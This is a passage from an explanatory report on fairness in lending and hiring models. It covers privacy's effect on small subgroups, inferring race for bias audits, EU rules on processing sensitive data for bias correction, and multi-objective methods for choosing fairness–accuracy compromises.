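Private training didn't always protect the people who lost accuracy. In the COMPAS data grouped by race, the smallest subgroup lost up to 49 points of accuracy, yet its risk score was within two points of guessing in only one of five private forests at ε = 3 and in none at ε = 5.

Some of the damage may be avoidable. The researchers kept most training settings the same for private and ordinary models, including a batch size of 64 for the private neural networks. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that larger batches reduce the harm to small groups. In the bank data, a private neural network combined with the disparate impact remover was 11 to 14 points more accurate for people with the favourable label than the ordinary version. Suleymanov and colleagues recommend using simpler models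 and reweighing when privacy matters most, and checking each subgroup closely.

### Which metrics to read together

A short list of metrics can mislead, as the bank data show. The table compares the audit's unrepaired decision tree with a hypothetical model that refuses everyone. The tree's figures are approximate because they use the subgroup shares and risk score from Chang and Shokri's version of the data. Balanced accuracy is the average of the true positive and true negative rates.

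| Metric | Decision tree | Refusing everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89% | 87% |
| Statistical parity difference | 14 points | 0 |
| Equal opportunity difference | 4 points | 0 |
| Average odds difference | 7.5 points | 0 |
| Highest risk score in any subgroup | 0.65 | 0.50 |
| True positive rate | 46% | 0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 71% | 50% |
| Theil index | 0.085 | 0.135 |

The last three rows show what is wrong with the useless model. A developer who looked only at the first five would choose it, giving up two points of accuracy for perfect fairness and privacy scores.

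Developers should therefore report any gap between groups with each group's true and false positive rates, which show whether the gap narrowed because one group did better or because both did worse. They should report each subgroup's risk score with the model's accuracy on new people from that subgroup, since a model that has learned nothing about a subgroup can't leak information about it. A low risk score should also appear with ε, because the score reflects only what a particular attack found, while ε describes the formal privacy guarantee. These checks require knowing people's sensitive attributes, which is itself a privacy risk. Developers should also report how many people each figure covers, because in a subgroup of 25, one changed decision moves the accuracy by four percentage points.

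## Whether developers should hold sensitive data to measure fairness

To calculate any group metric, a lender has to know which group each applicant belongs to, but many companies don't have that information. *Productionized Fairness Measurement Under Privacy Constraints* (Osoba, He and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 6% of LinkedIn's US members have told the company their race or ethnicity.

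Companies have good reasons not to ask people about their race, health or religion. A thief could steal the records, and a later manager could use them to discriminate. Osoba and colleagues add that even published totals can sometimes identify individuals. They note that such harms fall hardest on the people whom fairness measurement should protect.

Removing a sensitive attribute such as race from a model doesn't remove the gap in outcomes between groups, because other features carry the same information. Corbett-Davies and colleagues found unequal detention rates across racial groups with a risk model that did not use race, but they needed each defendant's recorded race to measure the difference.

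### Asking people directly

The simplest option is to ask applicants their ethnicity, keep the answers from the model and the staff who make decisions, and use them only to test for fairness. People know their own ethnicity better than a lender can guess it, so most of the error comes from differences between applicants who answer and those who don't.

LinkedIn tried to correct for members' differing likelihood of responding. The adjusted figures showed which group was worse off, but not reliably by how much, and each AI system would have needed its own adjustment. Developers need to know the size of a gap to decide how large a repair to make.

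Applicants bear most of the risk, since they can't take back an answer once it has leaked. The company risks legal penalties and the loss of its users' trust.

### Inferring groups from names and addresses

A company can also estimate race from information it already has. A common US method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), began in research on health disparities and spread to fair lending. It uses census figures to calculate

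probability of a group ∝ share of people with the surname who belong to the group × share of the group who live in the neighbourhood.

Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to group B and 40% to group A. Three in every 1,000 members of group B live in the applicant's neighbourhood, compared with one in every 1,000 members of group A. Multiplying the surname and neighbourhood figures gives 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 for group B and 0.4 × 1 = 0.4 for group A, so the applicant has a 1.8 / (1.8 + 0.4) = 82% chance of belonging to group B.

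Wrong guesses mix the groups, which can make a gap look smaller. Suppose the lender in the loan example guesses the wrong group for 20% of the people in each group, whether or not it approved them. The 500 people it labels A include 400 members of group A, of whom it approved 62%, and 100 members of group B, of whom it approved 38%. That makes 248 + 38 = 286 approvals.

| Wrong guesses | Approved among people labelled A | Approved among people labelled B | Gap | Disparate impact ratio |
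|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 310 of 500 (62%) | 190 of 500 (38%) | 24 points | 0.61 |
| 20% | 286 of 500 (57.2%) | 214 of 500 (42.8%) | 14.4 points | 0.75 |
| 30% | 274 of 500 (54.8%) | 226 of 500 (45.2%) | 9.6 points | 0.82 |

With 30% of guesses wrong, the model passes the four-fifths rule without changing a single decision. In general,

measured gap = true gap × (a − b),

where a is the share of people labelled A who belong to group A, and b is the share of people labelled B who belong to group A. With 20% of guesses wrong, a − b is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A lender that knew these shares could divide the measured gap by 0.6 to recover the true one, but it would need reliable answers from a sample of applicants to find them out.

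The formula fails if the errors are related to the decisions. Suppose the lender labels everyone in group A correctly but wrongly labels 100 members of group B as group A because they live in wealthy, mostly group A neighbourhoods. It approved 80 of those 100. The selection rate is then 390 of 600 (65%) among people labelled A and 110 of 400 (27.5%) among people labelled B, so the gap appears to be 37.5 percentage points instead of 24.

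LinkedIn uses probabilities instead of labels, so an applicant with an 82% chance of belonging to group B would count as 0.82 of a person in that group and 0.18 in the other. This can make the error worse. If everyone in the 20% example had an 80% chance of belonging to the group the lender guessed, the measured gap would be only 8.6 points. Fractional counting gives the right answer if people with the same surname and neighbourhood have the same chance of approval whatever their group, but developers can't assume this when testing for fairness.

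Correcting a model using inferred groups may also fail to help the true groups. *Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves that a model can be fair to the inferred groups and still unfair to the true ones, even when the developer always assigns each person to the likelier group. For example, the lender might approve 250 of the 500 people labelled A and 250 of the 500 labelled B. If 290 of those approved were actually in group A and 210 in group B, the measured gap would be zero and the true gap 16 points.

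*Beyond Internal Data* (2025) develops a more cautious method, which combines separate datasets and reports the range of results consistent with them. Suppose a lender approved 90 of 100 applicants from one district, and public data suggest that 80 of the 100 belong to group B. Since the lender refused only ten people, it must have approved between 70 and 80 members of group B, an approval rate of 88% to 100%. This method doesn't assign individuals to groups, but it depends on the public data being accurate for the people who applied.

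Inference shifts the risk onto people whose names or addresses are unusual for their group. They may not know that a company has guessed their race, so they can't correct a mistake. If the errors hide a gap between groups, the disadvantaged group also loses the chance to have it fixed.

### Leaving the data with a third party

An independent organisation could hold the sensitive data instead. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* explains that this organisation could test the company's model, help train a fairer one, or anonymise the data and make them less biased.

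*Co-designing for Compliance* (He, Baranowska and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for hiring that computer scientists and lawyers designed with a European job platform that has over 10 million candidates. Because applicants may feel they can't refuse an employer's request for sensitive data, an independent organisation asks for their consent instead, and only after they have learned whether they were successful.

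Asking applicants for sensitive data after the decision protects them but could distort the results, because rejected applicants may be less willing to answer. If half of the approved applicants in the loan example answered and only a fifth of the refused ones did, the selection rates among respondents would be 80% in group A (155 of 193) and 61% in group B (95 of 157). The gap would appear to be 20 points instead of 24.

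Some people don't trust third parties either, and others find it inconvenient to submit their data. The company can't check or debug records it isn't allowed to see. Applicants also face a greater risk of a leak if the third party has weaker security than the company.

### Measuring on encrypted or noised data

He and colleagues combine the third party with multi-party computation, which lets organisations calculate a result together without showing each other their data. The employer supplies the hiring decisions, the third party supplies the sensitive attributes, and both learn only the group-level metrics. The Boston Women's Workforce Council uses the same technique to compare wages by gender and race.

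Similarly, LinkedIn's testing team holds the estimates of race, while its product team holds the AI system's results.

1. Each team encrypts its list of member IDs with its own key, then the other team encrypts it again. The order of encryption doesn't affect the final code, so the teams can match members without seeing each other's lists.
2. The product team encrypts the result for each member.
3. The testing team multiplies each encrypted result by the member's probability of belonging to a group and adds up the products, without being able to read any of them.
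4. The product team decrypts only the totals, and the system deletes the data on individual members.

The encryption adds almost no error, but it can't correct a wrong guess about someone's race. If only one member of a group applied, the group's selection rate also reveals whether that person was selected. LinkedIn therefore sets minimum group sizes and requires legal approval for measurements. Its users still have to trust LinkedIn to keep its two teams apart, whereas Airbnb and Meta involve outside organisations in their measurements.

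LinkedIn also adds noise to members' own answers, so that nobody can work them out by comparing repeated measurements. It randomly changes some answers before using them. With k categories, it keeps the true answer with probability

e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1),

where ε is the parameter from differential privacy. With LinkedIn's six categories, it would keep 80% of answers at ε = 3 but only 35% at ε = 1.

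With two groups, an ε of 1.39 would change 20% of answers and shrink the lender's measured gap from 24 points to 14.4, as wrong guesses did. But because the lender would have chosen the error rate, it could divide the measured gap by 0.6 to recover the true gap on average. Dividing also magnifies chance variation, so the lender would need about 2.8 times as many applicants for an equally precise figure. Many employers have too few applicants for this, and He and colleagues favour multi-party computation for hiring because it needs no noise.

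### People who do not want to be classified

Some people object to being put in a racial category, however secure the data. LinkedIn's designers partly accept this objection. They refuse to assign any member a single race, and they delete their estimates of members' race after use, partly because the estimates may be wrong. But LinkedIn can still use a member's surname and location to estimate their race when they have declined to state it. The six racial categories may also group together people who don't see themselves as one group.

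This objection is strongest against inference, because a developer can infer what a person has refused to disclose. A company could let people opt out, but if those who opted out differed from everyone else, the results would be biased again. Osoba and colleagues reply that without any measurement, important biases would go undetected. That is a good reason to measure, but it doesn't justify keeping a permanent list of each person's race, since group metrics can be calculated from totals alone.

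### What EU law allows

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) prohibits organisations from processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so a lender can compare men with women under the GDPR's ordinary rules. Explicit consent is one exception, but people must give it freely, so an employer generally can't rely on it when recruiting.

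Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act of 2024 allowed providers of high-risk systems, who are generally the developers, to process special categories of data when "strictly necessary" to detect and correct bias. High-risk uses include credit scoring and software that sorts CVs, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* page. The permission did not cover deployers, the organisations that use the systems. He and colleagues also read it as ending once a system was on the market.

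In July 2026 the Digital Omnibus on AI replaced Article 10(5) with a broader permission, Article 4a. The European Commission had proposed weakening the test to "necessary" in November 2025. The EU's data protection authorities supported a broader permission but asked to keep the strict test (*EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026*, 2026). Negotiators restored it in May 2026 (Digital Watch, *EU reaches provisional deal on targeted AI Act changes*). The Parliament approved the law on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament, *AI Act* press release, 2026), and the Council did so on 29 June (EUbusiness, *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026).

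The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the official text. Article 4a covers these organisations:

| Who may process the data | Type of system | Permitted purpose, if strictly necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Providers | High-risk | Detecting and correcting bias under the AI Act's rules on training, validation and testing data |
| Deployers | High-risk | Detecting and correcting bias likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination |
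| Providers and deployers | Other AI systems and models | The same as for deployers of high-risk systems |

All of them must meet six conditions:

- Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical measures limit reuse of the data and protect them with state-of-the-art security, including replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people have access, under strict and documented controls.
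- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The organisation deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
- Its records explain why it needed the data and why other data would not do.

Extending the permission to deployers and other systems doesn't create a duty to look for bias. The permission rests on the GDPR's exception for substantial public interest, as the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains, so it doesn't depend on consent.

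Article 4a already applies, so providers can test their systems before the main duties for high-risk AI begin. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), those duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring and hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A separate proposal, called simply the Digital Omnibus, would amend the GDPR itself but is not yet law. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced the member states' negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reports that the member states want to keep the GDPR's current definition of personal data. They still have to negotiate with the Parliament.

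Under Article 4a, a bank that uses another company's credit model can now test it for ethnic bias without asking applicants for consent. But the ban on access by other parties appears to prevent the bank from passing the data to an outside auditor. The system by He and colleagues may avoid this problem because applicants consent to give their data directly to a third party. It is less clear whether a developer can use Article 4a to monitor a high-risk system after release, since the article's permission is still tied to the rules on development data.

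The duty to delete the data protects applicants but makes later audits harder. A bank can keep a count of the people approved and refused in each group, which lets an auditor recalculate the selection rates. But once the individual records are gone, the auditor can't check whether the bank put people in the right groups.

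## How multi-objective optimisation finds and compares compromises

A lender that can measure the gap between groups still has to decide how much accuracy to give up to narrow it. Multi-objective optimisation is a branch of mathematics that deals with conflicting aims. Its methods produce a set of models that each balance the aims differently, and a person then picks one.

Suppose the lender has the three models from the earlier example, where it lowered group B's cut-off in two steps, and then trains a fourth, called Extra.

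| Model | Error | Gap in selection rates |
|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| Moderate | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Equal | 0.20 | 0 |
| Extra | 0.17 | 0.10 |

All four are on the Pareto frontier, because none of them beats another on both counts.

### Weights and caps

The simplest method combines the two objectives into one number, error + w × gap, and trains a model to minimise it. The weight w sets how much the gap matters. At w = 0.1, narrowing the gap by ten points is worth one extra point of error. Without Extra, the Current model has the lowest total when w is below 0.1, the Moderate model when w is between 0.1 and about 0.36, and the Equal model when w is higher.

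Extra never has the lowest total, whatever the weight. Its total is lower than Moderate's only when w is above 0.5, but Equal's total is lower than Extra's whenever w is above 0.3. On a graph of error against gap, Extra lies just above the straight line that joins Moderate and Equal, and minimising a weighted sum can't find a point in that position.

Menon and Williamson's proof that the frontier is convex means it would have no dents if the lender could use every possible rule. Developers can only choose among the models their software can produce, so dents are common. Each weight also requires a new training run, and evenly spaced weights can give very uneven results. Here, every weight above 0.36 leads to the same model.

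A cap avoids the problem. If the lender minimises error among models with a gap of at most 0.10, it gets Extra. By varying the cap it can reach any point on the frontier, dented or not. The difficulty is that ordinary training software minimises a single quantity and has no way to impose a limit on another. Fairlearn's reductions method turns the capped problem into a series of ordinary ones:

1. Set a price for exceeding the cap.
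2. Convert the price into weights on the training cases, so that refusing someone in group B, for example, counts as a more expensive mistake.
3. Train an ordinary classifier on the weighted cases.
4. Measure the gap, then raise the price if the gap exceeds the cap or lower it if there is room to spare.
5. Repeat, and combine the resulting classifiers into one that chooses among them at random for each applicant.

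Choosing between rules at random fills in the dents in the frontier. If the lender used Moderate for a random five-sevenths of applicants and Equal for the rest, the gap would average 0.10 and the error 0.164, which beats Extra. Gupta, Kalampalikis and colleagues (2026) prove in *First-See-Then-Design* that, under their assumptions, randomising improves the frontier only where fixed rules leave such a dent. However, randomising also means that two identical applicants can get different answers.

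The reductions method trains a classifier in every round, and one cap often takes dozens of rounds. The method fails if no available model can meet the cap. The classifier it produces can also meet the cap on the training data but exceed it on new people, as an overfitted decision tree did in OxonFair's test.

### Evolutionary, gradient and hyperparameter search

Evolutionary search needs neither weights nor caps. The best-known algorithm, NSGA-II, works roughly as follows:

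1. Train a starting population of, say, 100 models with random settings.
2. Give the top rank to models that no other model beats, the next rank to those that only top-ranked models beat, and so on.
3. Within each rank, favour models that are far from their neighbours on the frontier, so that the population doesn't bunch together.
4. Create 100 new models by mixing the settings of good ones and adding small random changes.
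5. Pool the old and new models, keep the best 100 and repeat.

The algorithm can handle dents in the frontier and metrics that jump when a single decision changes. But 50 rounds of 100 models would take 5,000 training runs, and the final population is not guaranteed to be on the true frontier. One way to use the algorithm is to search over the weights on training records. *Discovering Trade-offs in Fairness and Accuracy* (Chowdhry, Aishwaryaprajna and colleagues, 2024) describes FOMO, which does this and sets the weights according to people's sensitive attributes.

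Chowdhry and colleagues also used multi-objective training on German Credit to compare accuracy with six fairness metrics. They found a trade-off for some metrics, but for others they found one model that was both accurate and fair, which ordinary training had not produced. The result fits the view that models can often be made fairer without losing accuracy, but the dataset has only 1,000 applicants, none recorded as a single woman, so some of the improvement may be luck.

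Ranking models by whether one beats another across all objectives works less well as the number of objectives grows. If the scores of 100 models were unrelated random numbers, about five models would be unbeaten on two objectives, 14 on three and 72 on seven. An algorithm balancing accuracy against six unrelated metrics would therefore have little basis for choosing between models. Real fairness metrics overlap, so the problem is usually milder.

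Multi-gradient training adjusts a single model to reduce both the error and the gap. At each step, the software calculates a gradient for each, pointing in the direction that increases it fastest. It then finds the shortest weighted average of the two gradients and moves the model's parameters in the opposite direction. If the gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1), that average is (0.5, 0.5), and a small step against it reduces both the error and the gap. Training stops when the gradients point in opposite directions, because the shortest average is then zero and any small change that reduces one increases the other.

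Each step takes about twice as much computation as in ordinary training, and each run ends at one compromise. Which compromise it reaches depends heavily on the starting point, so developers need many runs or a variant such as EPO, which steers training towards a chosen balance. The method also needs a smooth substitute for the gap, because a tiny change in a model usually reverses no decisions and so leaves the gap unchanged. The substitute can improve while the real gap stays the same.

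Hyperparameter search is the easiest method to add to existing work. The developer trains models with different settings, such as the depth of a decision tree, measures each model's error and fairness gap, and keeps the unbeaten models, as in fairkit-learn. More advanced versions use the results so far to predict which settings to try next. The search takes one training run per setting and works with any type of model. It helps little if none of the settings affects the gap, and the model that scores best in a long search may do so by chance.

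### Bilevel methods

*Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) uses a bilevel method, which puts one optimisation inside another, to correct a fault in training with fairness penalties or caps. Such training can narrow the gap between groups by serving one group worse and nobody better. Suppose one model makes errors on 10% of group A and 14% of group B, and another makes errors on 14% of both. The second model is on the frontier of total error and gap, but it is worse for group A and no better for group B.

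The fault also appeared in practice when Tanji and colleagues trained logistic regressions on three samples of US census employment data and gradually increased a penalty for individual unfairness. The resulting models were well away from the frontier of the two sexes' losses, so predictions for one sex could have been better without being worse for the other.

BADR has two levels. The inner level trains a model to minimise a weighted average of the groups' losses, and the outer level adjusts the weights to improve whichever fairness metric the developer has chosen. BADR updates both levels together, which avoids retraining the model from scratch each time the weights change. If each group's loss is convex, and at least one is strictly so, then for every model that is efficient in this sense, some choice of weights produces a model as close to it as desired. This guarantee doesn't extend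 to neural networks, whose losses are not convex. In tests with seven fairness metrics, BADR did better on the chosen metric than alternatives such as training for the worst-off group, without losing accuracy on new people.

BADR measures efficiency by prediction errors. When the lender moves from the Current model to the Moderate one, group B's error rises from 14% to 16% and group A's stays at 14%. By this standard the Moderate model is worse, even though it approves 20 more good borrowers from group B and equalises the odds. The method probably suits a developer who wants equally accurate predictions better than one who wants equal selection rates.

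### Adjusting the compromise after training

Most of these methods require retraining for each new compromise, which is a problem if a regulator tightens its rules after a model is in use. Moving each group's cut-off avoids retraining. Sakata and Fukuchi (2026), in *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, try to improve on this by preparing the model for later adjustment. They start with how much accuracy a developer regains by loosening a strict fairness limit. As in Menon and Williamson's formula, a changed decision affects accuracy more the further the applicant's chance of repaying is from 50%. Loosening the limit first changes decisions about applicants just beside the strictest cut-off. Of all the applicants whose decisions change, these have chances of repaying furthest from 50%, so changing their decisions regains the most accuracy.

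Their method, Guidance to Fairest-Boundary (GFB), therefore reshapes the features during training so that more of the people whose decisions could change lie close to the strictest cut-off. Slightly loosening the limit on the selection-rate gap then regains a lot of accuracy, and the developer can choose any limit later by moving the cut-offs. GFB is another bilevel method, in which the inner level trains the predictor and the outer level reshapes the features.

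GFB handles only two groups and yes-or-no outcomes, and it doesn't yet cover equalised odds. It also needs each applicant's group at decision time, so it faces the same legal obstacles as other methods that use separate cut-offs for each group. Because anyone with access can change the compromise in seconds, the lender would also need a record of who changed it and why.

### Comparing whole frontiers

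Comparing two methods means comparing the sets of models they produce, usually by hypervolume. This is the size of the region of results that are worse than at least one model in the set, bounded by a reference point that represents a very poor result. With two objectives, it is an area. The calculation below is for the first three loan models and uses a reference point with an error of 0.25 and a gap of 0.30.

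| Model | Width (0.25 − error) | Height added | Area added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.11 | 0.30 − 0.24 = 0.06 | 0.0066 |
| Moderate | 0.10 | 0.24 − 0.14 = 0.10 | 0.0100 |
| Equal | 0.05 | 0.14 − 0 = 0.14 | 0.0070 |
| Total | | | 0.0236 |

Adding the Extra model raises the total to 0.0248. A perfect compromise, with the Current model's error and no gap, would score 0.033, so the other three models cover 72% of the possible area and all four cover 75%.

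The choice of reference point can decide which method scores higher. With a reference error of 0.25, the Equal model on its own scores 0.0150 and the Current model 0.0066. With a reference error of 0.21, the Equal model scores 0.0030 and the Current model 0.0042, which reverses their order. Researchers should therefore choose the point before they see the results, or check several. Sakata and Fukuchi checked several, and the ranking of the methods they tested stayed largely the same.

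GFB was tested on two sets of face photographs, CelebA and UTKFace, and on Adult and COMPAS. Each GFB model was trained once and adjusted to ten limits, and the results were averaged over five runs. Higher hypervolume is better.

| Dataset | Cut-offs only | GFB | Better of two methods that retrain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 0.726 | 0.820 | 0.773 |
| UTKFace | 0.820 | 0.858 | 0.888 |
| Adult | 0.785 | 0.801 | 0.755 |
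| COMPAS | 0.760 | 0.816 | 0.841 |

GFB performs as well as methods that need a new training run for each compromise. But on the Adult dataset, its advantage over plain cut-offs is smaller than the variation between runs, which fits Cruz and Hardt's finding that cut-offs are hard to beat on tabular data. A lender using tabular data would therefore gain less from GFB than a company that works with images.

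Hypervolume ignores any model that another beats, so a method can score well while producing some very poor compromises. Sakata and Fukuchi therefore added an "inverted" hypervolume, measured from the best corner of the graph, which grows when a method produces poor models. GFB had the lowest inverted hypervolume on all four datasets, though plain cut-offs were almost as low on Adult.

Gupta and colleagues used hypervolume to measure the gain from randomising decision rules. When the same rule applied to everyone in Home Credit, a lending dataset, fixed rules covered 1% of the possible area on new applicants and randomised rules covered 30%. In a separate test on synthetic credit data, the gain disappeared unless a repaid loan earned more than a default lost. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* notes that real lenders usually lose more on a default than they earn on a repaid loan. They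 should therefore check for a gain before accepting the drawbacks of a lottery.

Özbulak, Jimenez-del-Toro and colleagues (2025), in *A Multi-Objective Evaluation Framework*, combine hypervolume with other measures, and their framework accepts any number of fairness metrics.

| Measure | What it shows | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | How good the whole set is | Depends on the reference point |
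| Uniformity | Whether the unbeaten models are evenly spaced | Bad models can be evenly spaced too |
| Spread | How much of each objective's range the set covers | Ignores everything between the extremes |
| Number and share of unbeaten models | How many options there are | Near-duplicates raise the number |

Suppose a method found only the Current and Moderate models. They differ by 0.01 in error, which is 17% of the 0.06 range, and by 0.10 in the gap, which is 42% of the 0.24 range. The standard spread measure multiplies these percentages to give 0.07. Özbulak and colleagues found that one narrow range can sharply lower the product, so they also offer the average, which is 0.29 here.

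Their software plots the measures on a radar chart and compares systems by the area each one encloses. The area is a doubtful summary because it weights every measure equally and depends on the order of the axes. The accompanying table, which lists each figure separately, is more useful. For example, a developer who wants many options can look at uniformity, while one who has already settled on a cap can ignore it.

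### Adding privacy as a third objective

With three objectives, the frontier becomes a surface. *FAIRPLAI* (Sanchez, Lopez and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that maps accuracy, fairness and privacy together and leaves the choice of compromise to a person. It trains models with different values of ε, the differential privacy parameter, and different fairness limits, using tools such as Fairlearn's reductions method. Five values of ε, ten limits and ten repeats to average out the noise would require 500 training runs. If all those runs use the same records, choosing the best model also gives a weaker privacy guarantee than training one model would.

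The person states their requirements in a fixed vocabulary, which the system converts into numbers. "Strict" fairness means a gap of at most three points, "moderate" five and "lenient" ten. "Very strong" privacy means an ε between 0.1 and 0.5. The system discards models that miss the fairness or privacy target and picks the most accurate of the rest. It then saves the requirements, the models that met them, the final choice and the reasons for it in a "selection contract" that an auditor can read.

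Sanchez and colleagues tested whether the selected models met their targets at ε = 1. The last column comes from a separate comparison in the same paper between ordinary models and models that were both fair and private.

| Dataset | Gap allowed | Gap reached | Accuracy required | Accuracy reached | Accuracy in the separate comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 5 points | 4 points | 80% | 82% | 51% |
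| Student grades | 5 points | 6 points | 75% | 77% | 57% |
| HIV drug trial | 3 points | 3 points | 70% | 72% | 61% |
| Diabetes survey | 5 points | 7 points | 78% | 76% | 66% |
| COMPAS | 5 points | 5 points | 75% | 76% | 69% |

The system met all its targets on three of the five datasets, but the two sets of accuracy figures are hard to reconcile. On Adult, predicting the lower income for everyone would be about 75% accurate, so a model with 51% accuracy would be useless and one with 82% would be good. Until someone repeats the experiment, FAIRPLAI is better evidence for a way of organising the choice than for the claim that fairness and privacy reduce accuracy only slightly.

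The shape of the surface also varied between datasets, so a lender can't rely on a frontier calculated from someone else's data. On COMPAS, the gap in selection rates fell from 24 points to seven as ε rose from 0.1 to 10, while on Adult it stayed between 16 and 22 points.

Translating between words and numbers caused some errors. The system converted 86% of plain-language requests into exactly the intended settings. Common errors included confusing "strict" with "moderate" fairness and equal opportunity with equalised odds. In the other direction, participants matched settings to the right explanation 91% of the time. Even a correctly matched explanation can mislead. The explanation for ε = 1 is that an observer "cannot confidently tell" whether someone's record was used, but the guarantee still allows an attack that is correct up to 73% of the time.

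### Several fairness metrics at once

*MMM-fair* (Swati, Roy and colleagues, 2025) presents a toolkit for developers who care about several sensitive attributes and are unsure which definition of fairness to use. The toolkit uses boosting, which builds a model from many small ones, each concentrating on the cases that the earlier ones got wrong. It adds a fairness term to this process, calculating a fairness gradient for each attribute, such as sex and age, and combining the gradients using weights that add up to one.

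A single run produces many candidate models. The toolkit plots the unbeaten ones, and the user compares them under definitions such as statistical parity and equalised odds before saving one. A language model can explain the results in a chat window. To reduce the risk of invented figures, ordinary code does all the calculations and the language model only describes their output beside the original plots.

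Swati and colleagues say MMM-fair reduces gaps without lowering accuracy, but they give no figures and have not yet done usability studies. The toolkit works only with tabular data and suits small and medium-sized projects. Users still have to name the sensitive attributes, so it won't reveal gaps for attributes they leave out. It is also uncertain whether such a display helps people choose better, since some participants in Johnson and colleagues' research failed to pick the fairest model even when they had all the information.

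### Accountability as a constraint or a record

None of these systems plots accountability on an axis, partly because it is hard to quantify. A more basic obstacle is that accountability depends on how an organisation behaves, which an optimiser cannot alter by changing a model's parameters. For example, two lenders could use identical models while only one of them answers complaints and corrects mistakes.

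Accountability can still limit which models the optimiser considers. A lender could rule out lotteries, separate cut-offs or models too complex to explain, then look for the best compromise among the rest. It can also measure how much such a rule reduces accuracy. In the loan example, a lottery reaches a gap of 0.10 with an error of 16.4%, while the best fixed model with that gap has an error of 17%. Banning lotteries therefore lowers accuracy by 0.6 percentage points, which the lender may consider small enough to accept in return for being able to give every refused applicant a reason. The other option is to leave the model unchanged and record who chose it and what they rejected, as in FAIRPLAI's selection contract.

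Some researchers optimise a related quantity, the fairness of a model's explanations. Popoola and Sheppard (2026), in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, give the example of two applicants who differ only in their group and both get a loan, but one's explanation puts more weight on debt and the other's on income. Outcome metrics would not detect this difference. However, Popoola and Sheppard argue that explanations produced after the fact cannot certify that a model's reasoning is fair. A model trained to score well on explanation fairness might learn to produce similar explanations while treating the groups differently.

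### Who should choose the compromise

Developers often set a fairness requirement before they know what they must give up to meet it. Gupta and colleagues recommend that the lender, the applicants and a regulator look at the frontier before anyone sets a requirement. They replace accuracy with the lender's expected profit, and they judge fairness by how decisions affect the average welfare of each group. An egalitarian score measures the difference between the groups. A Rawlsian score, named after the philosopher John Rawls, depends only on the group that is worse off.

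The choice between these scores greatly changes the frontier. On German Credit, the best rules with separate cut-offs kept about 98% of the maximum profit under the Rawlsian score, but completely removing the gap under the egalitarian score left less than 75%. The scores can also disagree in the loan example. If the lender refuses 35 borderline applicants in group A, the gap in selection rates narrows from 24 points to 17, which is an improvement on an egalitarian view. On a Rawlsian view, the lender has lost accuracy without improving fairness, because group B's selection rate is still 38%.

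A smooth curve can therefore hide value judgements. Somebody chose the groups, the axes and the values behind them before the committee saw the graph, and other choices would have put different models on the curve. Gupta and colleagues accept that people may dispute the welfare values, and Özbulak and colleagues warn that reducing fairness to mathematics can detach it from reality. These concerns are good reasons to draw several frontiers and to let the people affected help choose the axes, but weaker reasons to do without a frontier, because a developer who trains a single model makes the same judgements without showing anyone the alternatives.

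The people affected are often left out of discussions about which compromise to choose. In the lending example for MMM-fair, the team works for the bank, and FAIRPLAI gives the choice to domain experts, policymakers and organisational leaders. Gupta and colleagues include applicants in their framework, but their experiments compare sets of models without any negotiation with real applicants. A regulator could reasonably set the largest acceptable gap, with applicants' representatives helping to choose the metric and the lender choosing among the remaining models.

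Even a well-chosen committee can make poor decisions if the frontier describes only past applicants. *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* examines what happens when decisions change people's later chances. Suppose a default costs a lender five times what a repaid loan earns. The lender then expects only to break even on a first loan to someone with an 83% chance of repaying. If that person repays and their chance rises to 90%, the expected profit on the next loan is 0.4 times what a repaid loan earns. If they default, the lender can refuse them next time and lose nothing more.

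The researchers simulated 500,000 applicants using US credit scores for Black and white borrowers. A default lowered a person's score by 150 points and a refusal by 50. They trained models with fairness weights from 0 to 1, using the Rawlsian aim of reducing the refusal rate of the worse-off group. In each setting, for the models with the lowest weights, there was a fairer model that was better for either the lender or the worse-off group and no worse for the other.

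| Rise in score after repayment | Weights that were a mistake | Black applicants' cut-off at the lowest weight that was not |
|---|---|---|
| 37.5 points | Below about 0.09 | 620 |
| 75 points | Below about 0.19 | 580 |
| 150 points | Below about 0.27 | 550 |

With no weight on fairness, the cut-off for Black applicants was about 655. White applicants' cut-off did not change at these weights.

This is a good argument against choosing a model just because it looks most profitable on old data, but it doesn't support every kind of fairness. With the egalitarian aim in the middle setting, the lender did best with no weight on fairness, because the model also refused more white applicants, who were the majority. The simulation covers only one round of lending, and real scores may not change by such neat amounts.

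The simulation also shows that accuracy can rise because people are worse off. In one setting, repayment and refusal left scores unchanged, while default lowered them by 150 points. As the weight on fairness increased, the model approved more Black applicants who were likely to default, and their later chances of repaying fell. Accuracy then improved because more of the people the model refused would have defaulted. A measure of profit that ignored refused applicants did not improve. A lender that checks accuracy after changing its model should therefore also check whether each group's chances of repaying have risen or fallen.

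## When in development to measure fairness

A lender must collect the right data to plot a useful trade-off frontier, and it can act on that frontier only while it can still choose another model. The order in which it takes measurements therefore affects what it can still change.

| Stage | Decision | Measurements that inform it | What goes wrong if it waits |
|---|---|---|---|
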